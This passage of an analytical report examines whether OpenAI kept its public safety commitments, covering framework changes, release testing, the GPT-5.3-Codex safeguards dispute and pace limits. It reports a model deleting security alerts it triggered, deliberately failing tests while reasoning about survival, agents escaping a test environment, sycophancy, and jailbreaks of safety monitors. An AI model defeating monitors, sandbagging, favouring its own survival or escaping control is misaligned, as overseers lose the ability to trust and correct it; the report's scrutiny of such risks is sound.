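For self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI raised the threshold for a critical rating. Under the old version, a model was critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding a way to halve the compute that training needs. Now it must either be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress enough for OpenAI to make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this speed-up a lagging indicator. Staff who relied on it alone would recognise the danger only after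 months of very fast progress.

OpenAI also stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself on the internet as a critical capability. In 2023, this ability alone would have been enough to restrict further development. OpenAI moved it to a new list of research categories, which the company studies without setting separate thresholds for them, because it thought the ways such a model might cause severe harm were not yet well enough understood.

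### How binding is the framework?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the harshest assessment in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which examines what an object allows or pushes people to do, to sort the framework's clauses by strength, from those that merely allow something to those that require it. They found that the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks but requires no tests, and that it lets the chief executive release models despite the advisory group's objections.

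Coggins and colleagues are clearly right about the chief executive's powers, but their claim that the framework demands no tests is less convincing. OpenAI wrote that every covered model goes through automated tests before release, which reads like a requirement. The researchers discount it partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and partly because the chief executive can bypass the tests. The first reason would mean that no company policy could demand anything. They do show that nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the framework, which is a serious weakness in rules meant to restrain a company under commercial pressure.

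Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with MIT's catalogue of AI risks. OpenAI prioritizes testing in only three of the catalogue's 24 categories. Many of the others, such as toxic content and unequal performance across social groups, are unlikely to kill thousands of people, and OpenAI says it deals with lesser harms elsewhere. The comparison is more useful for showing which severe risks OpenAI left out, of which persuasion is the most disputed.

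### Persuasion leaves and partly returns

In 2023 OpenAI tracked how well a model could change people's beliefs. A model was high-risk if it was as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country, and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI called a model at the critical level "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The framework's first worked example was a model with a high persuasion score.

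OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025. It would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that much of the problem needed solutions across society. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its guidelines for how models behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

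Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would have to respond to persuasive AI but thought OpenAI still had to do its part. He also asked o3, OpenAI's new model, to evaluate the argument, and it recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.

That was a reasonable suggestion. OpenAI's argument works for models that can write a decent opinion piece or help a scammer, because the harms they cause are usually gradual and smaller than the framework's definition of severe harm. The argument is much weaker for a model with the critical level of persuasion that OpenAI had described sixteen months earlier. OpenAI had just created a list for capabilities that might become dangerous but did not yet meet the framework's criteria. It put nuclear weapons on that list and could have added persuasion.

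A related category returned in May 2026 in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules. It covers four risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, including election interference
- loss of control over a model

OpenAI set three tiers of danger for each risk except manipulation, for which it called its approach "exploratory". It believes that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand. So although OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk again, no test result for it would automatically delay a release.

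The new document is stricter in one respect, because it covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of deaths. OpenAI may not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it must record why it considers the risk acceptable. But OpenAI gives no figure for "acceptable" here either. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

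### If a rival goes first

The 2025 version also has a clause on what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces publicly that it is making the change
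- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to show this

OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the danger for everyone, so that its own safeguards would achieve less. If anyone can get detailed help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a strict rule at OpenAI stops few attackers but still inconveniences legitimate users.

Coggins and colleagues object that the clause makes it easier for the chief executive to release dangerous models when others do so. The conditions partly address this objection. A public announcement would let outsiders dispute OpenAI's reasoning, and the requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety". But OpenAI only has to exceed a particular rival's safeguards, so the weakest in the industry could determine how far it may lower its own. Each further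 release might also add little risk while the total keeps growing.

Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use this clause, because the advisory group considers the danger from models that other developers have already released when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group does not have to say publicly how much this affected its advice.

Under the clause, OpenAI can be less cautious if a competitor is careless. This is in tension with the February 2023 post, in which Altman treated the danger of a race as a reason for more caution. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might lead OpenAI to change its plans for releasing models.

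### When must OpenAI stop?

OpenAI has never published a general rule for when to stop a training run. The closest rules it has published are its limits on further development of Critical models. In 2023 Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he liked having one threshold for release and another for further training.

Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could keep developing a model that scored "critical" only if safeguards lowered its score to "high", although work to make the model safer could continue. OpenAI also needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless told to. It described a pause as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)".

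The 2025 version is more strongly worded, saying that if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development", but only until it has specified what safeguards and security a Critical model needs. The framework doesn't set that standard, so OpenAI could end a halt by writing one. The framework also requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient there too.

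Leaving the standard blank was defensible in April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but it did not make the update in time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the model later released as GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical. At that point, the company paused only the work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It described the safeguards for its first Critical model in the blog post *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before releasing the model.

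OpenAI has since become more specific about stopping work on a model, though again in blog posts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that watch reinforcement learning runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing a working stop rule, because it has a trigger, a deadline and a default action. However, it applies only to misbehaviour and would not stop a well-behaved model from becoming more capable than OpenAI can safely handle.

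In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation or nuclear power.

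Under such a rule, OpenAI would need a reason to continue training, whereas at present it continues unless it finds a reason to stop. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", offered only initial guidelines, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. It published another account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, but had not published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

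### Pulling a model from use

OpenAI has written the least about withdrawal. Under the 2025 framework, if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working, OpenAI will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to withdraw the model during the review, or specify what happens if the review finds them insufficient. The board could presumably order a withdrawal under its power to reverse decisions, but no rule sets out when it should. The safety drills in the 2023 version might have given staff practice in removing a model quickly, but OpenAI gave them a lower priority.

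The Frontier Governance Framework mostly adds assessment and reporting requirements. If OpenAI has good reason to think that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it will reassess the model and update its report on it, at least for models covered by European law. A separate plan for safety incidents includes steps to "mitigate and contain" them. Those steps could include withdrawing a model, but the published text sets no conditions for doing so.

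When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under this framework, it must record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning might no longer hold. A withdrawal standard could require OpenAI to publish those conditions and restrict or remove the model when one of them arises.

OpenAI can withdraw a model when it wants to. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour could endanger people's mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

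OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, after three days. By then users had widely reported the flattery, and some had found the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin", but he praised the longer one published on 2 May and compared it to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025).

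OpenAI responded quickly and fairly openly, but no published standard required it to. It relied on its own judgement and on a very visible public reaction. The Preparedness Framework did not apply, since flattery is not one of its tracked capabilities. The 2023 version would probably not have helped either, because a model can flatter users harmfully without being able to sway a whole country.

It was also an easy case, because everyone could see the problem and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. A rule agreed in advance would be most useful if a model were helping a few people plan an attack. Few users would complain, and OpenAI might have to disappoint millions of customers because of evidence it could not publish. OpenAI can no longer withdraw gpt-oss, because anyone can download the weights and OpenAI cannot delete other people's copies.

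### What "public" meant

OpenAI has gone a good way towards public standards in the narrow sense of standards that the public can read. Anyone can look up the High threshold for biology and argue that a model has crossed it, and critics can compare the 2023 and 2025 versions because OpenAI published both. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for any material change to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days.

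The sentence in the OpenAI post probably meant more than a company's own policy. Altman wrote about when "an AGI effort" should stop a training run or withdraw a model, which suggests common rules for every developer. The surrounding sentences discuss independent audits and government insight into training, so he evidently had outside checks in mind. It would also be odd to call a company's policy a public standard if the company can rewrite it at will.

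California and the EU now require OpenAI to have a published framework, which is a real change from 2023, but OpenAI still chooses most of the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Its recent policy papers suggest that it no longer considers this enough. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to set up "harmonized frameworks" for holding frontier developers accountable. Until they do, a rival can keep weaker rules, and OpenAI can respond by partly loosening its own.

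## Did OpenAI follow its own standards when it released models?

OpenAI has partly met the standards it set for its own releases. It tested its major models and usually published the results, but it rushed some tests and published at least two safety reports weeks after launch. In February 2026, it did not apply safeguards that its Preparedness Framework appears to require. OpenAI set the first of these standards in 2023. It promised in July to publish reports on significant new models, and in December it set limits on the risk a model could pose at release.

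In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved it. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. This was a serious failure of internal control, but it didn't breach OpenAI's 2023 statements because OpenAI hadn't made them yet.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big launch under the framework. Two months later The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date it had already chosen. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

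Most of the Post's sources were anonymous, but the central claim is well supported, because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed to the paper that testing took a single week. That person thought a week had been enough to finish the tests but agreed that the schedule was compressed. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

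The framework set no minimum time for testing. It allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and OpenAI announced at launch that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium in any category. OpenAI therefore kept to the rule. But a limit on risk works only if the tests are reliable, and a team that has a week and a fixed launch date is badly placed to report a high score. OpenAI published the full system card in August, nearly three months after it released the model.

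Later complaints about GPT-4o concerned a different kind of harm. In seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Even if the allegations are true, they don't show that longer catastrophic-risk testing would have helped, since those tests did not measure flattery.

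### A late report and a missing one

According to its own announcements, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, to ChatGPT's highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had finished its safety tests and internal reviews before the launch. It rated the model medium risk, a level at which its framework allowed release.

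The July 2023 promise set no deadline for such reports, so OpenAI kept it, but customers used the model for 23 days before anyone outside the company could examine its risk scores. OpenAI had done better with DALL-E 3, publishing the system card before it released the model.

OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. It released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing a company has done.

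OpenAI's explanation has some merit. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, but OpenAI already sold models that were stronger at reasoning, and the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. The second version of the framework, which OpenAI published the day after GPT-4.1 came out, made a similar distinction. In it, OpenAI promised to publish test results "for major deployments", and to apply the framework to smaller updates only if they might reach a danger threshold that its existing safeguards didn't address.

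However, OpenAI decides which models are frontier models, and without a report outsiders have little evidence to check that decision. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it provided some of the missing information by opening a web page with safety test results for its models.

### Less time to test o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving its own staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them told the paper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

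The paper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, and METR soon confirmed part of the story on the record, writing that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. The evidence that deadlines were short is therefore good. The evidence that they led testers to miss dangerous abilities is weaker, because nobody has pointed to one in o3 that a longer test would have caught. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

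Neither version of the framework specifies how long testing should take. But the tests are meant to show the most an attacker could get out of a model, and in the second version OpenAI conceded that any one-time test gives only a lower bound on that. A few days may be enough to run an automated test, but finding out what a determined person could do with the model generally takes longer.

The Financial Times raised two further complaints. One was about fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training. Here the purpose was to see how dangerous someone could make a model in a field such as virology. OpenAI had committed to testing such customised versions, but the newspaper found that OpenAI had done only limited testing, on an older, weaker model. Adler said the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed method for such tests.

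The other complaint was that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. A former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical", but for some models they were not. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested an early version of o1 that often made mistakes with its tools, and TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's safety report on o1 included results from a version other than the one it deployed. Testing an earlier version is sometimes unavoidable if outsiders are to start before the last weeks of training. But OpenAI promised in the framework to test the "deployment candidate", so it should at least repeat the important tests on the final model, or publish evidence that the changes didn't matter.

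### The first High models

OpenAI applied its rules most visibly in biology. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risk, the first time it had given any product that rating. It took precautions even though it had no firm proof that the agent could help a novice make a weapon.

Because of the rating, OpenAI added a two-stage monitor to the agent. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether an answer is safe to show. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-5 in August and to the models that followed, including the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it released with "the corresponding suite of safeguards we use for GPT-5".

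These precautions have a commercial downside for OpenAI, because filters that catch dangerous questions also block some harmless ones from paying customers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that such commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. OpenAI's commitments in biology held, at least as far as its published safeguards show, which is fair evidence against that argument. The group has a better case in cybersecurity.

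### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Altman announced that it was the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, states that the company could not be certain the model was capable enough to count as High, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of its warning tests. One of these tests simulates attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

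OpenAI had the safeguards against misuse that the framework requires before such a release. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, adapted the two-stage monitor used for biology, tracked suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to prove their identity.

OpenAI disclosed how well the safeguards worked. Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks that worked completely, along with 132 cases in which the monitor let through something it should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute built its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over its testers' jailbreaks, reasoning that an attacker would still have to get past its other defences. Its Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient.

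The hired testers had worked with GPT-5.2 models, not GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disclosed this and thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much.

### The disputed clause

The Midas Project's complaint was about a separate requirement, for safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's requirements for High cybersecurity included "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for any "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI needed these safeguards because it had rated the model High, and that it had not put them in place. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the omission would also break state law.

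The clause covers use inside OpenAI, so selling the model to the public without these safeguards would not in itself violate it. The alleged breach would have begun when staff started using GPT-5.3-Codex on a large scale, possibly before the launch. OpenAI hasn't published how many employees used the model, but it described a "large-scale monitoring system" covering internal use of Codex, which suggests that many did.

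OpenAI addressed the clause in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed such safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that have this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

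The phrase "in conjunction with" does come from the framework, but from the neighbouring column of the table, which describes the risks the safeguards are meant to address. One risk is that criminals could carry out many more cyberattacks, and the other is that a model with long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as the sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the model runs. OpenAI headed the safeguards column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is fair to infer that the safeguards against misalignment are meant for the second risk, and that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't pose that risk.

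The rest of the document fits this reading poorly. The requirement contains no condition about autonomy. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI had already planned to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model was also High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little.

The framework's list of arguments that OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report about misalignment begins with "Lack of Autonomous Capability." This suggests that a model's lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI treated it as a reason the requirement didn't apply.

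The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, though OpenAI may well have intended something narrower. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It could have amended the clause then, so that critics could debate the change before it mattered. Instead, it waited until the day it released the later model to explain what it had meant. It promised to clarify the wording in the framework's next version, which it has not yet published.

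### Was the model autonomous?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good reason to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI had only proxies to rely on, and it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no threshold for deciding when a model had it.

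The published results are mixed:

| Evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy | Evidence that it may have had it |
|---|---|
| It failed three of the 15 simulated attacks, including one that required evading a network's defences. | OpenAI wrote that its results in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". |
| It solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, run by the security company Irregular. | CAISI saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. |
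| OpenAI's tests ruled out that it could do the job of a mid-career research engineer. | The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. |

OpenAI's definition requires that a model be able to carry out something like a major cyberattack by itself, and deceive people if necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex may well not have met this definition, based on the evidence in the left-hand column.

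But OpenAI used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it went ahead because it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the rules would have required the safeguards.

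Some of the model's behaviour was the kind that such safeguards are meant to address. In one simulated attack, it found a key in a log file, used it to access the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. When OpenAI closed that gap, the model kept trying similar tricks. It had been told to carry out an attack, so this shows skill at defeating monitors but not that it would try to defeat OpenAI's own monitors unprompted. Apollo Research found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly, but was much better at sabotage than its predecessors when instructed to attempt it. Apollo also found that it sometimes failed tests on purpose, in some cases while reasoning about "optimizing for survival".

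OpenAI monitored how staff used the model, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm and would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. If the clause applied, OpenAI did not comply with it. Based on the framework's wording, OpenAI probably departed from its own rule. It disclosed the missing safeguards and its reasons, so it is hard to argue that it concealed them, although OpenAI refers to "activating the associated safeguards" in the system card's introduction without mentioning that some were absent.

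### What California did

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In the Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document for SB 53, OpenAI had committed to sorting each new model's risks, including loss of control, into tiers. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not include these tiers. The Midas Project counted three violations.

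OpenAI again expressed confidence in its compliance. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. The published system cards do not include the tiers, though OpenAI may have assigned them privately. A court would have to decide whether SB 53 required OpenAI to publish them. The Preparedness Framework is an incomplete substitute because it does not include loss of control among the categories it tracks.

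Bonta did act against OpenAI that autumn over the break-in at Hugging Face. By the end of September he had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its nonprofit parent in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

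Like the Midas Project's complaint, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." It also alleges that the company kept testing powerful models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them, admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these claims.

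The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, according to its cover page. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Bonta has not announced any action specifically over GPT-5.3-Codex, so no authority has decided which reading of the clause is right.

The Hugging Face break-in involved other models, so it can't settle what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But the agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and went unnoticed for days, which closely resembles the danger OpenAI had described beside the disputed clause.

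## Did OpenAI coordinate with other labs or agree to limit the pace of progress?

OpenAI shares safety information with its main rivals, but by early December 2026 it had not agreed with any of them to limit the pace of progress. In 2023 it raised three ideas for dealing with rivals: exchanging information about risks, agreeing to limit how fast compute or capability grows, and helping another developer instead of racing it when AGI is close. OpenAI has done the first, proposed a version of the second, and never said that the time has come for the third. Overall, it has *partly met* what it said about coordination.

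### Sharing information about risks

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would share information about risks with other companies. Five days later it founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum holds workshops and publishes technical papers on subjects such as testing models for biological risks. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

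In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts by hostile groups to misuse or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause serious harm

Such warnings are useful because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. But no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and the Forum doesn't publish what its members tell one another, so outsiders can't know how often or how quickly OpenAI warns a rival.

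The members also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that copied their models by training on the outputs. Such copying is partly a safety problem, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens all three companies' sales.

### Testing each other's models

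Much more is public about the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's released models in the early summer of 2025. Each company used its own alignment and safety tests, and both published their findings on 27 August. They used the ordinary developer interface but switched off some of the outer safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and were wrong more often.

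Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated conversations and tasks designed to elicit bad behaviour. It found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they were much more likely to help a simulated user with clearly harmful requests, including ones about drugs and weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

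This was real cooperation, and each company published results that were unflattering to itself as well as to its rival. But it required fairly little of them, and they continued to compete as usual. The models were already on sale, and neither company had to reveal how it had trained them or delay a release. In late July Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, although it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

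On this evidence, OpenAI kept its 2023 promise to share information about risks. Limiting the pace of progress would cost it far more.

### OpenAI's compute since 2023

In 2023, Altman tentatively suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. In OpenAI's February post, he added that slowing down together could matter even if solving technical safety problems did not require it, because society might need time to adapt.

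OpenAI has since expanded its compute about as fast as it could. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, a ninefold increase in two years.

Most of OpenAI's planned growth is still to come. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a programme to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX as partners. By November 2025, Altman was putting OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. According to CNBC, the company later gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030.

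These figures don't measure exactly what Altman had proposed to limit, because OpenAI also uses its data centres to run ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people and to test ideas that never become products. The compute used to train a single model also hasn't always risen. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI did not break its word by expanding, because Altman had written about an agreement among developers and none existed. But a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres will find it harder to accept a limit later, because it needs stronger models to earn the money back.

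### The idea comes back

OpenAI returned to the subject on 6 November 2025, the same day that Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles and to share "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", but did not say what those mechanisms might be. It also said that safety research could inform a decision on whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI gets closer to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

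In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. SmarterX, an AI education company, quoted Altman telling reporters that OpenAI had helped with the language of a petition on pacing. OpenAI's goals include building an automated AI researcher, so it was asking the government to help slow work that it was actively pursuing.

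In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the pace of self-improvement and called for international coordination. Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed, among other things, that developers wait a set time after training a powerful new model before using it to develop stronger AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

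The labs did not agree on any limits, though. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should regulate itself at all and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, but any limit that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader most, so companies that trail the leader have reason to distrust the terms.

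The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only document that all the main American developers signed that month, contains no known limit on pace. Brockman signed it for OpenAI on 29 September, alongside the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and to meet regularly to establish safety standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

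### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI became more specific in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026. In it, Pachocki proposed that developers measure their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and use it to set shared safety standards. Developers would adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on how to test models and check one another's safety claims.

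Perplexity is easiest to see with a small example. Suppose a model has to predict the next three words of a text, and it gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

1. Multiply the three probabilities, which gives 1/64.
2. Take the cube root, because there are three words. This gives 1/4, the typical probability of a correct word.
3. Divide one by the result. The perplexity is 4.

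On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect one would score 1, the lowest possible. (Real models predict tokens, which are often only parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and 2 is about 0.69. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores for the first time, and that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Stanciuc calls these perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so they must be losses. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its perplexity has fallen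 from about 2.7 to about 2.2.

That change looks small given the difference in ability between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so it is hard to say where a limit should go, and Pachocki didn't suggest a number.

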